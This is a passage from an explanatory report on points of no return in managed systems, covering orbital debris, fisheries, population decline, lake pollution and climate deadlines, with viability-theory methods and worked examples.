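About 60 per cent of the catastrophic collisions occurred between 900 and 1,000 km, where there are many heavy satellites and rocket stages and drag is weak. The number of objects in that band more than tripled in 200 years, and the probability of collisions among them rose tenfold, about what the N² in the simple equation implies. Yet 10.8 catastrophic collisions in 200 years is only one every 18 or 19 years on average. If the floor requires that debris not keep growing, and the action set contains only an end to launches, low Earth orbit had passed its point of no return by the end of 2004, though an observer then would have seen little sign of it.

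Johnson and Liou later explained in SpaceNews that they had assumed no launches in order to set a lower bound on future debris. They added that a Chinese anti-satellite test in 2007 and a collision between a US and a Russian satellite in 2009 had made the debris problem worse.

Removing debris could stabilise low Earth orbit, at least in models. *A sensitivity study of the effectiveness of active debris removal in LEO* simulated removing 5 to 20 objects a year from 2020, chosen by mass and probability of collision. NASA researchers concluded that removing about five well-chosen objects a year could keep the orbit stable for 200 years. But they assumed that operators would dispose of 90 per cent of new satellites and rocket stages properly, and that launches would continue at their 1999 to 2006 rate. Launch traffic has since grown enormously, so five is probably too few today.

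It is also unclear who could remove the debris. In 2006, Liou and Johnson found no method that was both technically feasible and affordable. A robot could attach a device that increases drag, but travelling between satellites in different orbital planes would take a great deal of fuel. Johnson had suggested saving some of that fuel by moving the robot to another altitude, waiting for the pull of the Earth's bulge to bring the orbital planes into line, and then moving it back. This would make removal slower, so it helps on the technology rung more than on the speed rung. Crewed spacecraft could not reach the most dangerous altitudes, and ground-based lasers would have needed impractical amounts of energy to shift such heavy objects. In *A parametric study on using active debris removal to stabilize the future LEO debris environment*, Liou (2010) also identified legal and political obstacles.

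Better behaviour by operators might slow the growth in debris. According to *Understanding long term OD population dynamics*, a 2013 study by the space agencies' joint debris committee suggested that growth might be no more than linear if 90 per cent of operators made sure their spacecraft fell back to Earth within 25 years. Debris would still increase, so this counts as success only if the floor for an acceptable outcome allows some growth.

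The latest European Space Agency (ESA) figures agree with the earlier work. ESA (2025) counted about 40,000 tracked objects in orbit, about 11,000 of them active satellites, and stated that active removal is now required. It said the missions to demonstrate removal were still in development, five years after the start date for removal in the sensitivity study. ESA (2026), published in May, simulates 200 years from the January 2025 population and again finds that debris would probably increase even if all launches stopped. If current behaviour continues, the number of collisions rises exponentially and the risk reaches four times the level ESA treats as a first target for sustainability. ESA acknowledges that any such target is subjective, and based this one on 2014 launch traffic and a 90 per cent success rate for disposal within 25 years.

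In the same report, ESA attributes 96 per cent of the present risk to inactive objects, most of it to spent rocket stages. Rules for new satellites cannot remove these objects. The crowded bands are therefore past the point of no return if people can only stop adding to them, but probably not if people can remove several heavy objects every year. Nobody can yet do that routinely, so the outcome now depends on whether the capacity to remove objects can grow faster than the number that need removing.

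### When recovery is possible but not worth it

At some point, operators might find it cheaper to abandon a crowded orbit than to clean it up. The orbit would then be lost even though people could still save it. Discussions of points of no return often fail to distinguish this point from the one after which the orbit can't be saved.

The bay has both kinds. A stock of 2,500 tonnes will recover if the boats stay in harbour for twenty years, but the villagers may not think the fish are worth the wait. In optimal control, the mathematics of finding the best course of action over time, the dividing line is called a *Skiba threshold*. It is a starting state from which two quite different plans are equally good. The best plan is to build the stock up on one side of the threshold and to let it go on the other. It is named after A. K. Skiba, who analysed such a threshold in a model of economic growth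 in 1978.

Suppose the villages are choosing between two plans. They can stop fishing until the stock reaches 8,000 tonnes, and then take 800 tonnes a year for ever, which is exactly what a stock of that size replaces. Or they can catch everything now and find other work. To keep things simple, fishing costs nothing and the price of fish never changes. If the stock needs T years to recover and the villages discount the future at a rate r, then waiting is worth

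(800 / r) × e^(−rT)

tonnes of fish today. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, a stock of 3,000 tonnes is worth restoring. It needs 13 years, so waiting is worth about 3,500 tonnes, against 3,000 from selling everything now. A stock of 2,500 tonnes is not, because after a wait of twenty years the future catches are worth only about 2,000. The two plans are equally good at about 2,700 tonnes. (A full calculation would compare every possible fishing plan, but it can produce the same kind of divide.)

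At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the threshold falls to about 2,080 tonnes, close to the biological floor of 2,000. The less people discount the future, the fewer recoverable stocks they give up on. Villagers who discount heavily might sincerely call a stock of 2,500 tonnes beyond saving. A subsidy or a change of mind could still save that stock, but not one of 1,900 tonnes, which is below the biological floor.

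### Fewer people, fewer ideas

The economist Charles Jones has found a trap of this kind in the future of the world's population. Many models of economic growth depend on people discovering new ideas, and assume that the population is constant or growing. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones asks what happens if it shrinks instead. In slides from the same year, he puts fertility in high-income countries at 1.7 children per woman, too few to replace the parents, though the conventional view is that the world's population will level off at 8 or 10 billion.

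A rough calculation shows why a shrinking population is so different from a constant one. If a population of 8 billion shrinks by 1 per cent a year forever, people will live a total of 800 billion more years, only as many as a constant population of 8 billion would live in a century. If each year of life improves technology by the same small percentage on average, the total improvement is also finite and living standards approach a ceiling, whereas with a constant population they would keep rising without limit.

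Jones describes two futures in his paper. In the "Expanding Cosmos", population and living standards both keep growing. In the "Empty Planet", living standards level off while the population dwindles. Jones found that if society waits too long to adopt the optimal policy, it can remain trapped in the second future even after adopting it.

People could in principle decide to have more children at any time, but after a long enough delay, the best plan by the model's own standard might no longer include rebuilding the population. One plausible reason is that a smaller population produces fewer ideas, so extra children take longer to speed up growth noticeably, while the cost of raising them begins immediately. In that case the trap works like a Skiba threshold, and perfect coordination does not help, because everyone would be following the best plan, which leads to the Empty Planet.

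The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that new ideas depend on the number of people. That link would be weaker if a growing share of people became researchers or if machines did more of the research. The second is how much the planner values future people. A planner who thought it important in itself that many people live might choose to rebuild a population that Jones's planner would allow to shrink. Her deadline would be later, and might not come until too few people were left for the population to recover.

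## Finding the boundary when the system can be modelled

The villages in the invented bay kept losing fish while they phased in their closure. A loss that people can slow only gradually continues after they start to act, as a train keeps moving after the driver brakes. An analyst with equations for how a system changes, and for what people can do to it, can calculate how much more will be lost from every possible starting point. That gives her the boundary for any state the system might be in, rather than one deadline for one set of circumstances.

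### Braking distance

Take a stock of 100 units that loses 4 units a year and collapses if it falls below 40. By acting together, the parties can cut the yearly loss by 0.4 each year, so they need ten years to bring it to zero. Over those ten years the loss averages 2, and the stock falls by another 20 units. They must therefore start while the stock is at least 60. For a yearly loss v that the parties can cut by b each year, the stock lost while braking is

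v² / (2b)

and the point of no return is the floor plus that amount.

| Yearly cut in the loss | Years of braking | Stock lost while braking | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 | 50 |

Doubling the cut from 0.2 to 0.4 gains 20 units, but doubling it again gains only 10.

Whether a stock can be saved depends on both its size and its rate of loss. Suppose the parties can reduce the annual loss by at most 0.4 each year. A stock of 55 that is losing 4 a year will collapse whatever they do. If it is losing only 2 a year, they can end the loss after the stock falls by another 5 units, and it survives easily. The state of the system should therefore include both numbers. In *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016) give the same advice for any system with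 inertia. For example, if rowers can change a boat's speed only gradually, its speed is part of its state.

The formula also gives the effort the parties need to survive. At a stock of 100, they need to cut the loss by 0.13 a year, which is a third of their full effort. At 80 they need half their full effort, and at 60 all of it. Many plans work far from the boundary, including some in which a few parties do nothing, but at the boundary the only plan that works is for every party to make its full effort.

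Lakes near farms have a similar kind of momentum. Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues (2021), in *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages*, describe a lake by L, the phosphorus that flows in from fertiliser and other sources, and P, the concentration already in the water. Farmers can change L only at a limited rate. P follows the equation

dP/dt = L − bP + rP^q / (m^q + P^q)

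The term bP is the phosphorus that settles or flows out. The last term is the phosphorus that the lake recycles, which rises steeply as P approaches m. In the paper's example, people accept concentrations up to 1.4 micrograms per litre. But with the paper's constants, recycling outruns the losses above about 1.09, even if the farmers have already cut the inflow to the least they can live with. The lake can therefore pass the point of no return while its water is still clear. If the inflow is still high, the boundary comes earlier, because phosphorus keeps building up while the farmers reduce the inflow.

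### Kernels and basins

The mathematics for such problems is *viability theory*, which Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators developed. It starts with a controlled system, meaning one that people can influence:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

Here x(t) is the state at time t, u(t) is the action people choose from their action set, and f is the rule that turns the two into the next state. The analyst also names a set K of acceptable states. The *viability kernel* of K contains every state from which some course of action keeps the system acceptable:

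Viab(K) = {x(0) in K : some sequence of actions keeps x(t) in K for all t}

The *capture basin* of a target set Z contains every state from which some course of action reaches the target:

Capt(Z) = {x(0) : some sequence of actions brings x(t) into Z in finite time}

Perfect coordination enters both definitions through the word "some". One successful plan is enough, however many bad ones there are.

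The point of no return is the edge of Capt(Viab(K)), the capture basin of the acceptable states that people can maintain. Using the kernel alone would set the boundary too early whenever a system can go through a bad period and recover. Suppose the parties in the example want the stock never to fall below 70, although it collapses only below 40. At a loss of 4 a year, they must begin braking by the time the stock reaches 90 to keep it from falling below 70. If they begin at 75, the stock falls to 55. But if they can continue cutting until the stock grows again, it will climb back above 70 and they can keep it there. A stock of 75 is therefore outside the kernel but inside the capture basin, whose edge is still at 60.

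For a system outside its kernel, Alvarez and colleagues suggest relaxing the constraints, allowing stronger actions, or altering the system itself. Altering the system is usually the hardest, since in their case it means changing the lake.

### Deleting states until nothing changes

Few systems have a formula as simple as v²/(2b). For the rest, a computer can find the kernel by elimination. It divides the possible states into a grid and starts with all the acceptable ones. It then deletes every state from which all available actions lead out of the remaining set. This may leave other states with no safe way forward, so it goes through the grid again, and stops when a whole round deletes nothing. Ocaña Anaya, De Lara and colleagues (2018), in *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models*, write one round as

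V(k+1) = {x in V(k) : some action u gives f(x, u) in V(k)}

where V(0) is the set of acceptable states. (In the full version, the rules can also exclude some actions, such as catches too small to support the fishermen.)

In the running example, a stock of 43 that is losing 4 a year falls to 39.2 within a year, even with full braking, so the first round deletes it. A stock of 46 losing 4 a year falls only to 42.2, so it survives the first round. But that round also deletes a stock of 42.2 that is losing 3.6 a year, so the second round deletes 46. The boundary rises as follows.

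| Rounds completed | Smallest remaining stock at a loss of 4 a year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 43.8 |
| 2 | 47.2 |
| 3 | 50.2 |
| 5 | 55.0 |
| 7 | 58.2 |
| 10 | 60.0 |
| 11 | 60.0 |

The states that remain after seven rounds are those that can avoid collapse for at least seven years. A stock of 59 is one of them, but it collapses in the eighth year, so stopping the calculation early gives a result that is too optimistic. To find a capture basin, the computer starts with the target and repeatedly adds any state from which some action leads into the set, until there are none left to add. Stopping this calculation early leaves out states from which people could still reach the target.

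A coarse grid can also give the wrong boundary. If the stock values are ten units apart, a stock of 40 that falls to 36.2 is still nearest to 40, so the computer may round it back up. It would then delete nothing and put the boundary at 40. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) explains that the standard version, by the mathematician Patrick Saint-Pierre, deliberately rounds in the system's favour by counting every grid point near the calculated destination as reachable. The result generally includes some states that nobody can save, though it approaches the true kernel as the grid becomes finer.

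The distance between the kernel's edge and visible failure varies widely between systems. Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, applied the deletion method to simple models of a running leg whose landing angle can be changed at every step. From almost every state in which the leg could take one more step, it could also keep running indefinitely. The distance is much greater for the stock in this report's recurring example, because its rate of loss carries over from year to year.

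Ocaña Anaya and colleagues found a case in which one round of deletion gives the exact kernel. They studied hake and anchovy off Peru, and required a minimum stock and a minimum catch of each. One round is enough if neither species would decline when both stocks and catches are at their minimums. From any state that survives that round, managers can fish both species down to their minimum stocks by the next period and keep them there. Because hake eat anchovy, a state with too many hake can be outside the kernel, since the anchovy would fall below their minimum before fishing for hake could help them.

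### Shelters, lakes and trenches

A kernel separates states that people can keep acceptable from those they can't, but it does not show how much work this takes. Heitzig and colleagues also distinguish states by the work required. They picture humanity in a boat on a river that is partly in the sun, which stands for acceptable conditions, and partly in the dark. The boat drifts with the current unless people row, and in some places the current is too strong to row against.

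| Region | What can happen from there |
|---|---|
| Shelter | The boat stays in the sun even if nobody rows |
| Glade | Left alone, the boat drifts into the dark, but people can row to a shelter without leaving the sun |
| Lake | People can stay in the sun by rowing for ever, or reach a shelter by crossing the dark |
| Backwater | People can stay in the sun by rowing for ever, but cannot reach a shelter |
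| Eddy | People can return to the sun again and again, but cannot stay |
| Abyss | The boat may be in the sun now, but will end up in a trench whatever people do |
| Trench | The boat is in the dark and can never reach the sun again |

Some dark places are not in the table because people can still row from them to a shelter or a backwater. For anyone who requires at least that acceptable conditions last, the point of no return is where these places end and the eddies and abysses begin. Heitzig and colleagues also mark a "no-regrets" boundary further upstream, beyond which people can no longer reach a shelter. They may still live well there, but they can never stop rowing. One example is a "machine world" in which humanity controls nature down to the smallest detail and has changed it too much to let it run by itself again.

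The same stock can belong to different regions, depending on what happens to the yearly loss when the parties stop working to reduce it. If the loss stays where they have brought it, a stock of 70 with no loss is in a shelter, and a stock of 70 losing 4 a year is in a glade. If the loss starts rising again as soon as they stop, there is no shelter, and both stocks are in a backwater. In either case, a stock of 55 losing 4 a year is in an abyss, even though it is 15 units above the floor.

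Kittel and colleagues translated the classification into viability theory so that a computer could apply it. Shelters are the viability kernel of the acceptable states when doing nothing is the only action. Allowing every action gives a larger kernel, which also contains the glades, lakes and backwaters. The capture basin of the shelters separates lakes from backwaters, since people can reach a shelter from a lake but not from a backwater.

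### A choice with a deadline

People in a lake have to choose between staying comfortable and becoming safe. In a *time-unlimited* lake they can put off this choice indefinitely, because some course of action keeps them in the lake. In a *time-limited* lake, every course of action eventually takes them out. They can still cross the dark to a shelter, or stay in the sun and lose access to the shelter for good. If they wait too long to choose, they will lose access to the shelter without meaning to.

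Kittel and colleagues illustrate this with a model of the world that has only three variables. A is the carbon in the air above its pre-industrial level, in billions of tonnes. Y is the world's yearly economic output, and S is its accumulated knowledge of renewable energy, measured by past production. They change as follows:

dA/dt = E − A/50

dY/dt = (0.03 − 0.0000857 A) × Y

dS/dt = R − S/50

E is carbon emissions and R is renewable energy production. Oceans, plants and soil absorb the extra carbon over roughly fifty years, and knowledge about renewables fades at the same pace. Climate damage cancels economic growth when A, the extra carbon, reaches 350 billion tonnes. Energy use rises with output, and renewables take a larger share of it as knowledge makes them cheaper. Acceptable states have at most 345 billion tonnes of extra carbon and at least $40 trillion of output.

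If nobody intervenes, the model world ends up in one of two conditions. Either renewables take over, carbon falls and output grows without limit, or the world keeps burning fossil fuels until climate damage stops its growth just outside the carbon limit. People can lower basic growth from 3 per cent to as little as 1.5, use taxes and subsidies to halve the cost of renewables relative to fossil fuels, or do both.

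Kittel and colleagues estimated the state of the world around 2015 as 240 billion tonnes of extra carbon, $70 trillion of output and a modest amount of renewable knowledge. The algorithm placed this state in a time-limited lake. People could stay within both limits for ever by restraining growth. According to the equations, holding basic growth at 2.7 per cent, a value the paper suggests, would eventually bring carbon to about 315 billion tonnes and output to about $44 trillion. That is acceptable by the model's standard, though output would be more than a third below its starting level. People could instead reach the shelter by promoting renewables, but they would exceed the carbon limit on the way, even if they also restrained growth.

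The equations suggest why there is a deadline. At the starting point and without any policy, more knowledge about renewables is lost each year than gained. Subsidies reverse this by doubling renewable production. Restraining growth speeds up the loss, because people learn by producing renewable energy and a smaller economy uses less energy. If people keep carbon down by restraining growth, their knowledge fades until even the strongest subsidy cannot make renewables competitive, and by then they are in a backwater. Carbon and output may both still be within their limits, so people could not tell from the usual indicators that they had lost the shelter.

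The better choice depends on how likely people are to maintain restraint and how dangerous it is to cross the dark, where carbon is above the limit. If restraint has a 2 per cent chance of lapsing in any decade, it has about a two in three chance of lasting 200 years and only about a one in eight chance of lasting 1,000. This is an argument for reaching the shelter, where safety no longer depends on restraint. But the model leaves out ice sheets, which could start to break up during the crossing. If crossing carries a large risk of permanent damage, people may do better to stay where they are and maintain restraint.

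The result illustrates a kind of problem but is weak evidence about the real world's position. Kittel and colleagues made coarse guesses for several quantities and deliberately chose a low figure for renewable knowledge. The dilemma also depends on the policies in the model. When Kittel and colleagues strengthened the renewable policy, many more starting points became glades, from which people could reach the shelter without exceeding either limit.

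### A kernel that shrinks

Mathias, Anderies and Janssen (2017), in *On our rapidly shrinking capacity to comply with the planetary boundaries*, applied the deletion method to DICE, William Nordhaus's widely used model of the climate and the economy. Their version has six state variables: the temperatures of the air and the ocean, the carbon in each, the world's capital, and the *emission control rate*, which is the share of emissions that policy prevents. A rate of 33 per cent in 2055 means that emissions that year are a third below what they would have been without the policy, not a third below today's. The people in the model choose how much to invest and how fast to raise the control rate, which in the main case they can at most double every five years.

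The grid has eleven values for each variable, which makes about 1.8 million states, and each of the eighteen five-year steps from 2010 to 2100 has 121 combinations of choices. That makes about 3 × 10^37 possible policies, far too many to test one by one. A computer working backwards from 2100 has to check each combination only once for each state and step, which takes fewer than four billion checks.

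Their main target was to keep carbon dioxide at or below 550 parts per million until 2100. They compared futures that follow DICE's no-policy path until effective policy begins, each with a different starting year.

| Policy begins | Lowest workable control rate in 2055 | Lowest possible peak (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 33% | 440 |
| 2025 | 35% | 495 |
| 2035 | 46% | 538 |
| After 2035 | None | Above 550 |

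The milestone for 2055 gives little warning of the deadline, because the first fifteen years of delay raise it by only two percentage points. The next ten raise it by eleven, and after that no rate is high enough. The possible peak gives a clearer warning because it moves steadily towards 550. If policy begins in 2035 instead of 2010, the control rate has to rise by an average of 71 per cent every five years instead of 61 per cent, yet the lowest concentration achievable by 2100 is about 455 parts per million instead of 375.

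A world that reaches the milestone of 33 per cent in 2055 still has to bring its net emissions to zero by 2090 at the latest to stay within the limit. It can start that low only because the model lets it double its rate every five years. Mathias and colleagues also tested slower increases. If the rate can rise by only 20 per cent every five years, it would have had to be about 33 per cent already in 2010.

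Raising that maximum from 20 to 40 per cent increased the number of states that people could save by more than raising it from 40 to 100 did. The gains diminish in the same way in the running example, and simple arithmetic suggests why. A rate that starts at 4 per cent takes about 88 years to reach full control if it rises by 20 per cent every five years, 48 years if it rises by 40 per cent, and 23 years if it doubles. The first increase in capacity shortens the time by 40 years and the second, larger increase by only 25, so beyond a certain point, being able to cut faster later does little to make up for a late start.

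Cutting emissions was not enough to meet the stricter target of 350 parts per million in 2100, which Hansen and colleagues had argued for. Tripling the maximum rate at which cuts could increase still left carbon dioxide at 355 in the best case. The target became reachable once people could also remove carbon from the air, at up to a tenth of the emissions they would otherwise have produced. They still had to leave the no-policy path by 2020 and start removing carbon before about 2060.

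Mathias and colleagues warn against using their numbers directly in policy, because the results depend heavily on assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions, the damage from warming and the technology for removing carbon. The coarse grid is another reason for caution. The finding that delay shrinks the set of workable policies is more reliable than any of the percentages.

### Switching fuel too late

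*The Anthropocene Generalized* (Frank, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2018) models imaginary civilisations on other planets, drawing partly on the history of Easter Island (University of Rochester, *Alien apocalypse*). Each population grows by using resources, which changes the planet and eventually makes it harder to live on. The simplest of the three models has one resource. Another adds a second resource that does a different amount of damage, and the last also allows runaway changes in the planet. In all three, some populations settle at a sustainable level, others boom and then partly die off, and others collapse almost to nothing.

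According to Popular Science's *Could astrobiology research convince us to fight climate change?*, Frank was most surprised that a civilisation could switch to the less damaging resource and still collapse long afterwards. For much of that time, the civilisation and its planet seemed steady, just as they did in the runs that ended well, so anyone watching would have concluded that the switch had worked.

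The simulations are good evidence that a late switch can be too little, but they do not show that these civilisations had passed their point of no return before they switched. A simulation that ends in collapse shows only that one policy failed, while a kernel calculation has to show that every policy in the action set fails. A civilisation that switched at the same date and also halved its energy use might have survived, in which case its point of no return would have been later than the switch.

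### Many variables, rival models and noise

The deletion method becomes unmanageable as the number of variables grows. With 100 values for each variable, a system with two variables has 10,000 states and one with six has a trillion. Heim and Spröwitz note that using a grid makes the general problem intractable, and that faster approximate methods exist for certain classes of system, usually with at most six to ten variables. A realistic model of the climate or an economy has far more variables than that.

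Analysts therefore have to simplify, and leaving out the wrong variable can move the estimated boundary a long way. In the running example, an analyst who ignored the stock's rate of loss would put the boundary at 40 instead of 60. She would call a stock of 50 safe, though at a loss of 4 a year it is certain to collapse. Before trusting a small model, it helps to check whether anything it omits has momentum of its own.

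People may also disagree about the equations. If they believe they can cut the loss by 0.8 a year but can manage only 0.2, they will wait until the stock is down to 50, which is 30 units below the true boundary. Alvarez and colleagues consider a committee of farmers and local officials who share goals for the lake but have different models of how it works. The researchers propose a *guaranteed viability kernel*, the set of states that the committee can keep acceptable whichever member's model is right. In the running example, if the members' estimates of the yearly cut are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the guaranteed boundary is 80.

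A state that every model counts as savable may still be outside the guaranteed kernel, because the models may require different actions. Two engineers could agree that a reservoir can be saved but disagree about whether to release water or hold it back. Each additional model can shrink the kernel but never enlarge it, and one very pessimistic model can empty it. The committee would then learn that no plan works under everyone's model, but not whether the lake is lost.

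Random disturbances blur the boundary too, as they did in the climate runs where chance determined which tipped. Heitzig and colleagues leave a margin around their regions so that a small enough disturbance cannot push a system out of them. Kittel and colleagues drop this margin to use the standard algorithm. Real disturbances can be much larger than either approach allows for. A stock that starts at exactly 60 ends its ten years of braking at 40, so one bad year would destroy it.

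Suppose that random events add or remove some stock each year, independently, with a standard deviation of one unit. Over ten years the standard deviation of the total change grows to about 3.2 units, and the parties would need to start at about 65 to have a 95 per cent chance of finishing above the floor. If they knew that no year could remove more than one extra unit, they could instead prepare for ten bad years in a row by starting at 70. But if disturbances can be of any size, no starting stock is certain to survive for ever, so the kernel is empty. The analyst then has to choose how many years the stock must last and how large a chance of failure the parties will accept in order to get a useful boundary.

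## Turning the boundary into a latest date for action

An analyst who knows where the boundary lies and how fast a system is approaching it can work out when the system will get there. In the running example, a stock of 100 units loses 4 a year. It falls another 20 units during braking, so the parties have to start by the time it is down to 60. If they do nothing, it reaches 60 in year 10. It doesn't reach the floor of 40 until year 15, so people who watch for the collapse itself will think they have five more years than they do.

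The parties have to agree before they can slow the decline. If negotiations take six years, they must begin by year 4, when the stock is still 84, more than twice the floor.

### When the floor is uncertain

Year 4 looks exact because the example puts the floor at exactly 40. Suppose biologists can say only that it lies somewhere between 20 and 60, with every value equally likely. If braking starts in year t, the stock bottoms out at 80 − 4t, and it collapses if the floor is higher than that. For any t between 5 and 15, the chance of collapse is

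(60 − (80 − 4t)) / 40 = (t − 5) / 10

Each year of delay in that period adds ten percentage points to the risk. The latest date therefore depends on the parties' *risk tolerance*, the probability of failure they are willing to accept.

| Accepted risk of collapse | Latest year to start braking | Latest year to open talks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | Already passed |
| 10% | 6 | 0 (at once) |
| 30% | 8 | 2 |
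| 50% | 10 | 4 |

The average floor is still 40, so an analyst who planned around it would again tell the parties to open talks by year 4. She would be accepting an even chance of collapse, perhaps without realizing it.

The length of the negotiations is uncertain too. Suppose talks open at once and take anything from two to ten years, again with every value equally likely, so that the average is still six. The risk of collapse is then almost 16 per cent instead of 10. Finishing before year 5 adds no safety, because the risk is still zero at that point, but each year after that adds ten percentage points. Subtracting an average lead time from the boundary therefore gives a date that is too late for anyone who wants to keep the risk to 10 per cent.

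### Dating the climate's point of no return

Climate scientists have computed dates of this kind, but not with the deletion method from viability theory. Van Zalinge, Feng and colleagues (2017) explain in *On determining the point of no return in climate change* that the "curse of dimensionality" limits that method to models with a few variables. Their climate model, PlaSim, has around 100,000 variables.

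They used two shortcuts. To predict temperatures, they took 200 simulations in which the carbon dioxide in the air suddenly doubles, and measured how the world's average temperature responded year by year. They then treated any other path of carbon dioxide as a series of small steps, each followed by a scaled-down copy of that response, and added the copies together. This method, called *linear response theory*, gave them the expected temperature and its spread.

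The second shortcut was to choose a family of emission cuts and test only the strongest, instead of searching through every possible plan. If the strongest cut fails, all the others fail too, because faster cuts always mean less warming in this model. The shortcut would not work in the three-variable model that Kittel and colleagues studied, where the strongest restraint on growth could let people's knowledge of renewable energy fade.

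Their point of no return is the first year in which even the strongest cut fails to give a 90 per cent chance of keeping warming in 2100 below 2 °C. When they assumed that people could control the concentration of carbon dioxide directly, the point of no return fell around 2050. When people could control only emissions, it fell between 2022 and 2029, depending on the emissions path before the cuts. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time, so its concentration keeps rising after emissions begin to fall. Governments and industries also need years before they can start cutting emissions.

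The effect of risk tolerance depended on how much the model's temperatures varied. In PlaSim, where they varied little, demanding a 99 per cent chance of success instead of 80 per cent brought the date forward by only six years, from 2057 to 2051. The same change brought it forward by 69 years in a much simpler climate model, which van Zalinge and colleagues had given large random fluctuations to illustrate the method. An analyst whose model leaves out important sources of uncertainty could wrongly conclude that demanding a higher chance of success barely changes the date, and her date for a cautious decision maker would be too late. Van Zalinge and colleagues put little weight on their exact dates, because PlaSim is highly idealised and warms too much in response to carbon dioxide.

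Several of the same researchers improved on this a year later in *The point of no return for climate action* (Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues, 2018), which presents a small model that imitates a large collection of climate models. It calculates how much of each year's emissions stays in the air, how much the extra carbon dioxide changes the planet's energy balance, and how the temperature responds. Random terms reproduce the spread of results among those models, so they represent scientific disagreement as well as natural variation. The small model is quick enough to run thousands of times for each policy, and the share of runs that end below the limit gives the probability of success.

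Emissions follow the equation

E(t) = E₀ × e^(0.01t) × (1 − a(t)) × (1 − m(t))

Without any policy, emissions grow by 1 per cent a year. The share of energy from renewables and other clean sources, *m*, was 14 per cent in 2015. The share of the remaining emissions that people capture and store, *a*, starts at zero. Once the policy begins, both shares rise by the same number of percentage points each year. A moderate policy raises each by two points a year, which takes 43 years to make all energy clean, and a fast policy raises each by five, which takes about 17. An extreme policy, included as the limit of what is physically possible, ends emissions immediately.

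The table gives the latest year in which each policy can begin and still keep warming in 2100 below 2 °C.

| Policy | 50% chance | 67% chance | 90% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 2040 | 2035 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Fast | 2050 | 2045 | 2036 | 2032 |
| Extreme | 2056 | 2051 | 2042 | 2038 |

Aengenheyster and colleagues use 67 per cent as their standard, so their main result is 2035. Anyone accepting at most a 5 per cent risk of failure would have had to begin the moderate policy by 2022. The fast policy gains ten years over the moderate one in every column. An overnight stop, which nobody could carry out, gains only six more. Even the moderate policy is ambitious, since the clean share rose by less than half a percentage point in the decade before 2015.

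Removing carbon dioxide from the air delays the main date by seven years, from 2035 to 2042, but this would require building a very large industry. In the scenario used, removal rises towards 4.2 billion tonnes of carbon a year in the second half of the century, more than a third of average annual world emissions in the model between 2015 and 2025.

The 1.5 °C limit leaves much less time. For a 67 per cent chance of staying within it, the moderate policy had to begin by 2018, or by 2026 with large-scale removal, and the fast policy has to begin by 2027.

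All these dates refer to the start of the cuts. If governments needed six years to agree on the moderate policy, as in the running example, they would have to open talks by 2029 to begin the cuts in 2035.

The dates also depend on a forecast that begins in 2015, so anyone using them in 2026 has to check it against what happened since. For a 67 per cent chance of staying below 2 °C, the model allows 424 billion tonnes of carbon from 2015 onwards, and it assumes that the world used up 109 billion of them by 2025. If measured emissions were higher, the true dates are earlier than those in the table. (The comparison needs care with units, because many published budgets count carbon dioxide, which weighs 3.67 times as much as the carbon in it.)

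According to Aengenheyster and colleagues, the climate scientist Thomas Stocker calculated in 2013 that cuts of 5 per cent a year would have to begin by 2017 to keep warming below 2 °C, and that 1.5 °C was already out of reach at that pace. He attached no probability to these dates. When Aengenheyster and colleagues switched off the random terms in their own model, their date for the moderate policy moved later, from 2035 to 2038, so the lack of probabilities does not explain why Stocker's date was eighteen years earlier than their original one.

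The pace of the cuts explains little of the gap either. Emissions that fall by 5 per cent a year add up to about twenty years' worth at the starting rate, and the moderate policy releases about the same amount if it begins in 2025. The gap must come mostly from other assumptions, probably including how much warming a given amount of carbon causes.

Aengenheyster and colleagues describe their dates as robust to within a few years, which seems slightly generous. A 10 per cent change in the strength of the warming effect moves the 2 °C date for the extreme policy six years earlier or eight years later, about as much as large-scale carbon removal does. Measuring warming from the eighteenth century instead of the late nineteenth adds 0.13 °C to the warming so far and makes one of the 1.5 °C dates six years earlier. The researchers also acknowledge that the dates may be a little optimistic, because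 the model treats other greenhouse gases crudely and lets the temperature temporarily exceed the limit before 2100.

### Urgency as a ratio

Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019), in *Climate Tipping Points*, combine the time left and the time needed in a formula for how serious an emergency is:

E = p × D × τ / T

Here p is the probability of a bad outcome and D is the damage it would do, so p × D is risk as insurers define it. τ is the reaction time, and T is the time left to intervene. The ratio τ/T measures urgency, and if it exceeds 1, "we have lost control". According to Common Dreams (2019), the researchers thought T might already be close to zero for some climate tipping points, while reaching net zero emissions would take thirty years. Martin Siegert of Imperial College London called the work valuable and "a little speculative", and added that perhaps it needed to be.

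The ratio is easy to get wrong. In the running example, the parties need six years to negotiate and ten to phase out the loss, and the stock is fifteen years from the floor. If they open talks at once, they can start the phase-out in year 6, when the stock is 76. It then falls to 56 and stays there, well above the floor. Yet dividing the sixteen years they need by the fifteen they have gives 1.07, which wrongly suggests that they have already lost control.

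The mistake is to count the phase-out as ten years of full losses, when it uses up only as much stock as five such years. The ratio should be 11/15, or 0.73. Alternatively, the analyst can exclude the phase-out from the reaction time and measure the time left to the boundary instead of the floor, which gives 6/10. The two ratios differ at first, but both reach 1 in year 4, the true deadline for opening talks.

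The same correction applies to the thirty years to net zero, because emissions that fall steadily to zero over thirty years add up to only fifteen years' worth at the starting rate. The correction makes no difference if T really is zero, but if T is twenty, it could determine whether there is still time to act.

The ratio is more useful than the full formula. As T approaches zero, E grows without limit, so the highest scores go to cases in which nobody can react in time. More effort at prevention achieves nothing in those cases unless it shortens the reaction time. Cutting emissions might still be worthwhile to slow the damage, which Lenton and colleagues thought was possible even for tipping points that were dangerously close. But an analyst would have to estimate how much damage the cuts prevent, which E does not measure.

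### How far and for how long

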